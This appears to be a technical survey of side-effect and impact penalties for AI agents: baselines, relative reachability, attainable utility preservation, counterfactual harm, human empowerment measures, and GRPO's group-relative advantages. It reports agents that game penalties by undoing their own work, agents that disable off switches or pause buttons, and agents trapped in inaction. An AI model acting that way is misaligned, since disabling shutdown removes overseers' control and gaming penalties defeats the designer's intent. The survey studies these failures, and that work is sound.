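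A second option is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot gains nothing by taking it. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which nobody managed to switch the system on as their comparison. Later papers usually use one in which the system is present but does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that these two worlds differ slightly, because a system's presence can affect its surroundings.

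This impact baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break, and a robot gets 50 points for lifting it off. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With a penalty of 1 point per step and 15 steps remaining, a robot that leaves the vase safe ends with 35 points. A robot that collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt keeps nearly all of them. Undoing one's own effects to avoid the penalty is called offsetting.

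Designers can remove this incentive with a stepwise impact baseline, which resets the comparison at every step to what would happen if the system did nothing from its current state onward. The robot then receives one penalty for lifting the vase, at the moment it earns the reward. Afterwards, doing nothing matches the baseline, so the robot has no reason to put the vase back.

Comparing only the states right after an action misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at first, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the robot did nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the robot acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing at all. Lindner and colleagues object that this misjudges any action that needs a follow-up. In the simulation, for example, a robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing.

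*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where even this version fails. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points. The simulation predicts the breakage as soon as the robot opens the door, so the robot loses the 10 points then, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the robot receives no further penalty for leaving it open. Closing the door takes an extra step and does not recover the 10 points.

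If the robot had never acted, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would have survived, so that impact baseline does give the robot a reason to close the door and protect the vase. The same incentive leads the robot to break the vase in the belt example.

The stepwise impact baseline also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If a system is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty then doesn't discourage spilling coffee in the car, because that is no worse than crashing. Comparing with a driver who did nothing from the beginning may not help either if, as in an example from Lindner and colleagues, the system takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

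### Relative reachability

The deviation measure needs an estimate of an optimum. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. This is the optimal value of the goal "reach y". It is 1 if the system is already there and 0 if it can never get there.

One simple penalty is 1 − R(current state; impact baseline), which measures how hard it is to get back. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states:

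d = (1/|S|) × Σ over states s of max(R(impact baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room contains two vases, so there are four possible states, and γ is 1. While both vases are intact, the robot can still reach all four. Breaking the first vase rules out the two states in which that vase is intact, for a penalty of 2/4. Breaking both rules out three states, for a penalty of 3/4. The simple measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

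Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds, using both relative reachability and attainable utility, which replaces the states with a set of arbitrary reward functions. The table shows the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99.

| Test | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
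| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Some failures in the table left the agent doing worse than it would with no penalty. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Relative reachability with the wrong impact baseline reduced both scores to 0. In the box test, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and relative reachability helped with every impact baseline. The simple measure failed that test every time because moving the box in any direction was irreversible.

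With γ at 1, relative reachability doesn't penalise reversible changes such as lifting the vase, so the agent passed the vase test even with the never-acted impact baseline. But in another test, the same combination led the agent to disable its off switch. Penalising gains in reachability as well as losses prevented this, but brought back offsetting in the vase test.

These results show the penalties at their best. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each test and kept the one that scored highest on the designer's true preferences. A designer with a new task couldn't measure that score so easily. The tests also didn't include the open door example, which the stepwise impact baseline would have failed.

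### The wrong counterfactual and the wrong prediction

Bad forecasts did not cause the failures in the table. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and it still put the vase back on the belt. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) treats the choice of comparison and the quality of the system's world model as separate problems. More data can improve a forecast, but it can't fix a penalty that uses the wrong counterfactual.

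But a bad forecast can produce the same behaviour as a bad choice of baseline. Suppose a robot uses the never-acted baseline but wrongly predicts that the sushi would stay on the belt. It will then count the customer's meal as damage and take the dish away, just as it would if its baseline were the starting state.

This error would cancel if the penalty were a plain subtraction. In an episode of fixed length, the world in which the system never acted is the same whatever the system does, so it would contribute the same amount to every policy's penalty and not affect how policies compare, as with V* on a single task. But the penalty would then reward the system for keeping as many states reachable as possible, and the robot would take the sushi even with a perfect forecast. Relative reachability prevents this by giving no credit for gains in reachability. The impact baseline then affects behaviour,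 and so do errors in predicting it.

Better forecasts can cause new problems. Naiff and Goel warn that as a system's model of the world changes, its measure of impact may drift from what people mean by "impact". The system may also be able to influence the prediction that its penalty depends on.

### When every action looks large

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. Alice wins instead of Bob, partly because the voter had apricots instead of biscuits. A comparison with the one world in which the AI never acted would count the election result as the AI's impact. Weather is similarly sensitive to small disturbances, so almost any movement eventually leads to a different world.

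Suppose a robot earns 5 points for crossing a room. Any movement changes the future weather, which adds 100 to the measured deviation, and breaking a vase on the way adds 1 more. If the penalty weight β is above 0.05, the penalty for crossing exceeds the reward, so the robot stays still. If β is below 0.05, the robot moves, but the penalty for breaking the vase is less than 0.05 points. If the shortcut through the vase saves 0.1 points, the robot will take it whenever β is low enough for it to move.

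More accurate prediction makes this worse, because the system foresees more of these differences. Lindner and colleagues also doubt the usual way of choosing β, which is to start high and lower it until the system does something useful, because one reduction may take the system straight from doing nothing to causing harm.

Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to compare probabilities. They divide possible worlds into coarse groups, using millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

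R = max over groups of |P(group | system on) − P(group | system off)|.

Nobody could have predicted that apricots would help Alice, so her chance of winning is about the same with the system on or off, and breakfast incurs almost no penalty.

The designer still has to choose the variables. Naiff and Goel discuss a system that calculates that its actions will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Lindner and colleagues add that chaotic effects can appear in coarse variables too, and that an advanced system may replace the variables with finer ones. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that implemented the comparison of probabilities.

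Averaging over chance also creates a problem. Krakovna and colleagues consider a room where a person may walk in and, one time in ten, knock over a vase. They want the robot to leave the person alone in that one case and to keep the vase intact in the other nine. Suppose a robot always stops the person and then breaks the vase itself one time in ten. The vase is as likely to break as if the robot had never acted, so comparing probabilities would show no impact. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore hold chance events fixed and compare with what would have happened on that occasion. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator, and in chaotic surroundings it would again make every action appear to have a large impact.

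### Protecting future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the system to do something else in the same place. They add a reward for the optimal value of possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state. On its own, this would encourage the robot to save the sushi for later. They therefore compare the robot with an imaginary one that followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode. In a world without chance, the value of each task is then

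min(optimal value from the current state, optimal value from the default state).

If the customer eats the sushi by default, every task that involves it has a value of 0, and rescuing the dish can't raise that value. Breaking a vase that would have survived lowers the value of every task that needs the vase. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this reward never encourages interference in a world without chance. In their grid worlds, the exact version of the reward avoided both interference and side effects wherever they could compute it, while a version that learned the values did so less reliably.

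The comparison runs from the start of the episode, so the robot closes the door on its way to the shop, but it may also put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing this through the task reward, by paying the robot for as long as the vase is safe instead of once for lifting it. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to stop the robot undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects.
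- Many tasks have no clear point of completion.
- A robot that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

They suggest using a causal graph to identify the changes that result from completing the task, so that the penalty discourages the robot from undoing those changes but not others. This works only if the task has a definite goal and the designer has such a graph. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise that permits offsetting within a limited time. A robot could then close a door it had just opened, but would have no incentive to reverse an old change that people had come to rely on.

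*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the more basic objection that these methods protect the agent's own options. If a robot locks a gate and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could reach before, but a person without a key can't.

### Comparing with a policy known to be safe

For the car on the winding road, a designer could have the penalty compare with following the road instead of doing nothing. This comparison is sensible, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that writing one takes experts a long time and isn't always feasible. Marklund and colleagues describe a related proposal from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, in which the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. The designer then has to predict what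 the human would do.

Doing nothing can also be wrong even when it doesn't harm the surroundings. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a stepwise penalty in a grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child. The task reward depended only on reaching a goal quickly. In one layout, the vat stood on the direct path, so an agent with no penalty freed the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes just by taking that path. The penalty reduced this to 0.3%. The person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for smashing the vat but not for leaving them there. When Tong and colleagues added a separate reward for improving the trapped person's prospects, rescues rose to at least 99.5% in all four layouts with a trapped person.

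### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure what happens to a person instead of what happens to the surroundings. They define the harm of an action as the expected value of

max(0, utility after the default action − utility after the actual action),

given what actually happened. The system then maximises utility minus λ times harm, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives.

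Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

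This definition wouldn't count an improvement, such as freeing someone from a vat, as harm to that person. But it requires the person's utility function, and impact penalties were meant to spare designers from specifying everything people care about. It also needs a causal model of how each action leads to its outcomes. Survival statistics alone can't show who would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues can still put an upper limit on the harm when the causal model is unknown.

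The designer still has to choose the default. Richens and colleagues suggest varying it with the question, using a placebo to judge a medicine and standard clinical practice to judge negligence. The choice can change whether an action counts as harmful. Withholding treatment causes no harm if the default is no treatment, but it causes an expected harm of 0.3 if the default is treatment 1, because 30% of patients die who would have survived with that treatment.

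### Language-model agents

Little work from 2025 and 2026 trains language-model agents with penalties of this kind. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied such agents' side effects at evaluation time, for example by replacing real tools with simulated ones to see which risky actions an agent takes. Other researchers block dangerous actions from outside the model while it runs.

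*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same counterfactual to these agents, to decide which of their actions carry a risk that an insurer should price. An action qualifies if, compared with doing nothing or an agreed default, it changes the likely state of something outside the agent, such as a ledger or database, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. Payments and emails can qualify, but internal reasoning doesn't. Doing nothing is often easier to define for software than for a car, though an agent that stops halfway through moving a database is in much the same position as the driver.

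Two other methods address the weight of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the attainable-utility approach to any scoring function and adjusts the weight during use, with guarantees on how often violations occur. *RLVP* (2026) penalises verifiable missteps on the way to an outcome and describes an "inaction trap", in which an agent trained only on the penalty learned to avoid it by doing nothing useful. Success fell to zero in every run. *RLVP* recommends keeping the reward for the outcome as the main signal, adding credit for doing what the rules require, and beginning training with a few successful demonstrations without violations.

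## What happens when the ability to reach goals must be learned before it can be protected?

Relative reachability needs an optimal value for every state the system might need to reach. A designer can calculate these values in a small grid world, but not in an environment with billions of states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty that uses only a few goals, whose values the system can learn from experience.

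Designers often specify a reward wrongly and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment it needs. The robot should therefore keep its ability to pursue the correct goal, even before anyone has told it what that goal is. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tries to achieve this by preserving the robot's ability to pursue other goals, which can be chosen at random.

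### How the penalty works

1. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the system doesn't have to pursue. In the 2019 experiments, each one gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1.
2. For each auxiliary goal i, the system learns to estimate Q*ᵢ(s, a), the optimal Q-value of each action a in state s.
3. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and adds up the differences: Σᵢ |Q*ᵢ(s, a) − Q*ᵢ(s, nothing)|.
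4. The system receives its task reward minus λ × penalty / Σᵢ Q*ᵢ(s, nothing), where λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose three auxiliary goals have Q-values of 10, 6 and 4 if a robot does nothing, and 10, 2 and 3 if it breaks a vase. The differences add up to 5, which is a quarter of 20, the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the default in 2019, the robot loses about 0.17 points for breaking the vase.

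The penalty counts gains as well as losses, as does the version of relative reachability that stopped the agent from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch counts as a gain because it raises the value of every goal that the robot must be running to pursue.

Random goals can stand in for the correct one only if their optimal values tend to rise and fall together. If these values were unrelated, a designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage the right side effects.

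### Optimal values in theory, learned values in practice

The theory behind AUP concerns optimal values. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that if a system can move between two states, in either direction, within k steps, their optimal values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, this limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to reverse and 8.75 for one that takes ten. An irreversible change can alter the value by up to 33. AUP should therefore give a robot only a small penalty for moving a crate that it can easily put back.

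Learned Q-values don't have to obey this limit. A network may wrongly assign very different values to two neighbouring states, which penalises a harmless action. Its values may also fail to drop when a pattern is permanently lost, which leaves a harmful action unpenalised.

If an error raises both Q-values in the comparison equally, it cancels. Random errors don't average out, because the formula takes absolute values. Suppose each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An action with no effect then has an average absolute difference of about 1.13 per goal. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, because the formula compares it with itself, so noise in the estimates favours inaction.

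### The first tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one possible side effect, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The agent learned its auxiliary Q-values partly by acting at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 episodes. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect.

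The version that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test because the penalty for disabling the switch was too small, not because its estimates were poor. An agent perfectly pursuing the auxiliary goal "stay switched on" could wait one step and disable the switch on the next, so waiting lowers its score on that goal by only 1 point. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1 before scaling, although a real shutdown would reduce the score by 250 with a discount factor of 0.996. Comparing against a simulated future in which the agent keeps doing nothing gives a much larger penalty, but it requires a model.

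The discount factor also had to be high enough for the Q-values to be a useful measure, but low enough for the agent to learn them easily. Low discount factors made the Q-values depend on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement was penalized heavily. In the crate world, results were best at about 0.996 and declined closer to 1, where the agent needed more experience to learn the values.

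### SafeLife

In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent.

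Learning a random reward for every possible screen would have taken far too much experience. The researchers instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network called an autoencoder to compress each screen into a single number. They used that number, which they had not designed to represent green cells, as the reward for the only auxiliary goal.

A second network then learned Q-values for this goal over a million steps. The researchers froze that network and trained the agent on its real task for the remaining 3.9 million steps, raising λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The formula used the frozen network's outputs in place of Q*, so later experience could not correct them. One task needed an extra million steps of training.

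The table compares AUP with ordinary training by the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects relative to ordinary training | Reward relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy version | 28% | Somewhat higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build grey cells, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

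A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in the second and third tasks, though it earned less reward. Little changes by itself in those tasks, so this penalty nearly measures the side-effect score directly. AUP's advantage was greatest in the fourth task, where cells appear at random and comparison with the starting state makes the least sense. There, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

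The researchers trained each agent on a set of eight random levels and tested it on the same eight, and the results also varied noticeably from one set to another. In a separate series of runs on the easy task, AUP with the same settings earned 98% of the ordinary reward but caused just over half of the ordinary side effects, compared with 28% of those side effects in the main experiment.

### What made it worse, and what might explain it

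Turner and colleagues varied the auxiliary goal, the number of levels and the penalty's weight. They could measure the effects but mostly had to guess why they occurred.

| Change | What they measured | What they suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary reward from a random formula applied to the screen, with no autoencoder | Little or no reduction in side effects on most tasks | The autoencoder gives the goal more structure |
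| Autoencoder with up to 64 numbers instead of one | Usually more side effects, and auxiliary goals that were harder to learn | Poor Q-values |
| More training levels | More side effects, and less reward with a one-number autoencoder | One number can't represent so many levels, so the goal becomes noisy |
| Four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one | Poor results | No explanation |
| Final λ above 0.5 instead of 0.1 | The agent stopped moving | Penalties too large for the agent to adapt its behaviour in time |

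The random formula had one success. In the task with randomly appearing cells, it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of the side effects.

Nobody compared the frozen network's Q-values with the true optimal ones, which would be very hard to calculate in SafeLife, so the link between poor Q-values and side effects is plausible but untested. The slow learning of some auxiliary goals is indirect evidence for this link. The result with four or eight goals is harder to explain this way, and it contradicts the 2019 experiments, where more goals reduced side effects.

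It is also unclear why AUP succeeded. Agents with the penalty sometimes learned the task faster than agents without it. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have acted as an extra reward that happened to guide learning. If so, some of the benefit had little to do with preserving the ability to reach goals.

Still, the estimates were good enough to help. Even with its worst settings, AUP caused fewer side effects than ordinary training for every number of levels tested, including when every episode used a new level. In that case, AUP with an autoencoder that encoded its input as 16 numbers reduced side effects without lowering the reward. The most obvious failure was an agent that did nothing, which is easy to notice.

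### Estimating what a person could do

AUP protects the system's own options. Several objectives from 2025 and 2026 instead aim to protect or increase people's options, which are harder to estimate. A system can find out what it could achieve by practising an auxiliary goal, but its own practice doesn't show what a person could achieve, so it also needs a model of how that person would act.

One family of objectives uses empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone whose actions make no difference has none. The original definition takes the maximum over all the ways the person might act. Many recent methods use "effective empowerment" instead, which depends on how the person actually behaves.

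Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to a coding assistant. They used a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of code a programmer might type next. The assistant learns to write code that the model finds highly probable, because typing it would give the programmer little influence over the program. It learns to stop where the model's predictions are uncertain and leave the decision to the programmer.

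In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one that limited the length of its suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But the study measured satisfaction, not empowerment, and the training programs were written by a language model, not by people. The cut-off for "predictable" is also a matter of judgement. It was a total probability of about 80% in tests with simulated programmers, but the researchers chose about 6% for the human study after a pilot. If the model misclassifies a real design decision as routine code, training rewards the assistant for making that decision for the programmer.

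Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built grid worlds in which an assistant moves boxes for a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. In 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The researchers kept both people's behaviour fixed, so the bystander never learned to work around the assistant. They argue that AUP and relative reachability could miss this harm, because a place may stay reachable even when the bystander's own actions no longer determine whether they get there.

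Empowerment can fail even with perfect estimates, because it includes influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One interface lets them flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals. They have eight choices at each step, including leaving the switches alone, so their empowerment is 9 bits. Another interface lets them reach whichever goal they want, but their empowerment is only 3.7 bits. A system that maximises empowerment would provide the switches and leave all four goals out of reach.

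### Measuring power by goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid this problem by considering goals directly. Their robot doesn't try to guess what a person wants. It considers many possible goals and estimates, for each goal g, the probability C(g) that the person would reach it if they tried. With the researchers' preferred settings, the person's power is

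log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over the possible goals.

Someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 0.5 and the power is −1 bit, so the measure favours reliable options.

AUP's Q-values describe what an agent could achieve by acting optimally, whereas C(g) describes what a fallible person would achieve. The 2025 model assumes that people sometimes follow habits and otherwise tend to choose better actions over worse ones, with a parameter β setting how reliably they do so. It also assumes that they hold fixed beliefs about what others will do and expect the robot to take the worst action its commitments allow. This last assumption, which Heitzig and Potham say isn't meant to be realistic, gives the robot a reason to make commitments that people can rely on.

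The robot first learns how a person would pursue each goal, and then learns its own policy. In a small grid world, a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The researchers had not tested the method with real people.

### What misjudging a person would reward

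Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove several guarantees for power measured in this way. They note that the guarantees hold for the modelled person, and for the real person only as far as the model is accurate. The harm from an inaccurate model depends on the decision.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) works out how many options a robot should offer. More options help only if people can find the one they want, and with the settings above the best number is about e^β − 1. If β is 2, the robot should offer 6 options, and the person picks the intended one about 60% of the time. A robot that overestimates β as 3 would offer 19, which would lower the success rate to 29% and the person's power from about 1.1 bits to 0.7. This failure is mild because the person still has more power than with a single option.

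Overestimating a person's reliability matters more when actions are irreversible. In another of their examples, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the best policy is to ask for confirmation once, which results in mistakes in about 1 in 80 completed actions. If the robot estimates the error rate at 1%, under the same formula it obeys immediately, and 1 in 10 completed actions is a mistake.

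With several people, an error in estimating what one of them can do can reverse the ranking of two actions, even though the 2026 objective gives extra weight to whoever has least power. In a simple case where everyone can reach each of their options with certainty, and with the weighting that the 2025 paper recommends, the robot tries to minimise the sum of 1/(number of options) over all the people. Suppose Ann has 2 options and Ben has 4, and an action would leave Ann with 1 and Ben with 16. The sum would rise from 0.75 to 1.06, so the robot should not take the action. But if the robot overestimates Ann's options, giving her 8 now and 4 after the action, it calculates a fall from 0.38 to 0.31 and takes the action.

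Underestimating people can be worse, because a robot that overestimates how much they need its help may disable its own pause button. Heitzig and Potham also consider whether the robot would let a person pause it. Let p be the chance that the person pauses the robot at each opportunity, d the number of bits of power the person loses while it is paused, and γ the robot's discount factor. When the person has a lot of power either way, the robot prefers an enabled pause button to a disabled one only if p × d × γ is below 1. If p is 0.2, d is 4 and γ is 0.99, the product is 0.79 and the robot leaves the button enabled. If the robot underestimates the person's power while it is paused by 2 bits, its estimate of d rises to 6 and the product to 1.19, so it disables the button.

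## What do group averages and standard deviations do to language-model training?

The reference values so far have come from a solver, a second agent, a learned network or a model of a person. The one that developers use most to train language models on reasoning is the mean score of a few answers to the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, subtracts this mean from each answer's score to get the group-relative advantage. It then divides by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean) and makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to the result.

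Suppose four answers to a maths problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

Three related methods differ from GRPO in what they subtract or divide by. PPO, the older standard, subtracts the reward predicted by a separately trained value network. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other answers. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right" (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025), omits the division by the standard deviation and an adjustment for answer length. The table gives the advantages for the same four answers, assuming that PPO's network correctly predicts a 10% success rate.

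| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value network's prediction | Nothing | 0.90 | −0.10 | The true one |
| RLOO | Mean of the other answers | Nothing | 1.00 | −0.33 | The true one |
| Dr. GRPO | Mean of the group | Nothing | 0.75 | −0.25 | Proportional to the true one |
| GRPO | Mean of the group | Standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 | Can differ from the true one |

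PPO and GRPO also limit how far each update can move the model, a step called clipping. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping introduced no systematic error in their experiments, so the rest of this comparison omits it.

### Subtracting the group's mean

Each answer's own score is part of the group mean, so this policy-gradient baseline depends on the answer, which the theorem behind such baselines doesn't allow. For ordinary rewards, the dependence turns out to be harmless. Write R for one answer's reward, μ for the mean of all G answers and b for the mean of the other G − 1. The group's total reward is R + (G − 1)b, so

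R − μ = [(G − 1)/G] × (R − b).

The second factor is RLOO's advantage, and the theorem does apply to it because b doesn't depend on the answer. With four answers, subtracting the group mean therefore gives three quarters of the true update on average, and a trainer can compensate by raising the learning rate by a third. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) and *Le Critique* (2026) both give this identity.

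Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, nevertheless found a bias by looking only at mixed groups, which contain at least one right and one wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, and each group has four answers. All four are wrong in 65.6% of groups and right in 0.01%. The other 34.4% of groups are mixed and contain nearly all of the correct answers, so their average success rate is (0.1 − 0.0001)/0.344, or about 29%. This is well above 10% because every mixed group has at least one correct answer out of four, which is a success rate of at least 25%.

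In mixed groups, the trainer compares answers with a mean that is almost three times too high. In unanimous groups, every answer's reward equals the mean, so every answer gets an advantage of zero.

| 10% success rate, four answers | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.9 | 0.676 | 0.675 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.277 | −0.075 |

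The last column is exactly three quarters of the first. A wrong answer loses too much in a mixed group and nothing in a unanimous one, and these errors balance, so the conditional bias is compatible with the proof that the expected update stays proportional to the true one. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the group mean is unbiased when unanimous groups count. On easy prompts, the bias reverses. At a 90% success rate, the mean of the mixed groups is about 71%, and wrong answers there lose 0.676 on average instead of 0.9.

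Many trainers throw unanimous groups away, since they produce no update. Whether this matters depends on what replaces them:

- If the trainer leaves the gap empty, nothing changes.
- If the trainer fills the gap with other prompts drawn at random, every prompt's expected contribution grows by the same factor. The 10% prompt survives only 34% of the time but pushes 2.9 times as hard, on average, when it does.
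- If the trainer keeps sampling the same prompt until its group is mixed, the two effects no longer cancel. The 10% prompt then counts for 2.9 times its normal weight, and a prompt with a 50% success rate for only 1.14 times.

Even in the last case, the expected update for each prompt keeps its direction. The only change is that the hardest and easiest prompts get more weight relative to the others.

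Many groups can be discarded. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 maths problems, each with the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts. With eight answers per group, 44% of groups would be unanimous, and with 64 answers 17% still would. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, observed that mixed groups fell below 40% late in training. They rank the answers within each group so that the model can also learn from unanimous groups. But a correct answer that ranks low among other correct answers can then get a negative advantage, so they limit how negative that advantage can be.

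Yang and colleagues respond to the conditional bias by giving correct answers more weight and wrong answers less on prompts that look hard compared with the model's recent record, and doing the reverse on easy prompts. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised GRPO's average score on five maths benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7. On one of these benchmarks, the gain came almost entirely from the hardest problems. These results are good evidence that extra emphasis on rare successes helps, but they don't show that GRPO's expected update was wrong before, since the change in emphasis could help just as much if the original update had no bias.

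### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division does change what the model learns. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt with right-or-wrong rewards. Without the division, the expected update follows ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so the division turns the update into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin(√p)].

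The two sides are equal because the slope of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) concluded from this in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the prompts, while RLOO maximises the average of p. Both averages are highest when the model solves everything, but the same increase in p can raise them by different amounts.

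The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 at a 50% success rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Suppose a change to the model raises its success rate on one prompt from 5% to 10% and lowers it on another from 50% to 42%. The average success rate falls by 1.5 points, so RLOO discourages the change. GRPO's objective gains 0.19 on the first prompt and loses 0.16 on the second, so GRPO encourages it. Liu and colleagues called this a difficulty bias and dropped the division to remove it.

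The weight applies to each point of success rate, and success rates near 0 or 1 are usually harder to move. In a simple model with one adjustable number per prompt, ∇p is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the update for a prompt with a 5% success rate is 19% as large as for one with a 50% success rate. With the division, it is 44% as large. Prompts of medium difficulty get the largest updates in both cases, but the division makes the difference smaller.

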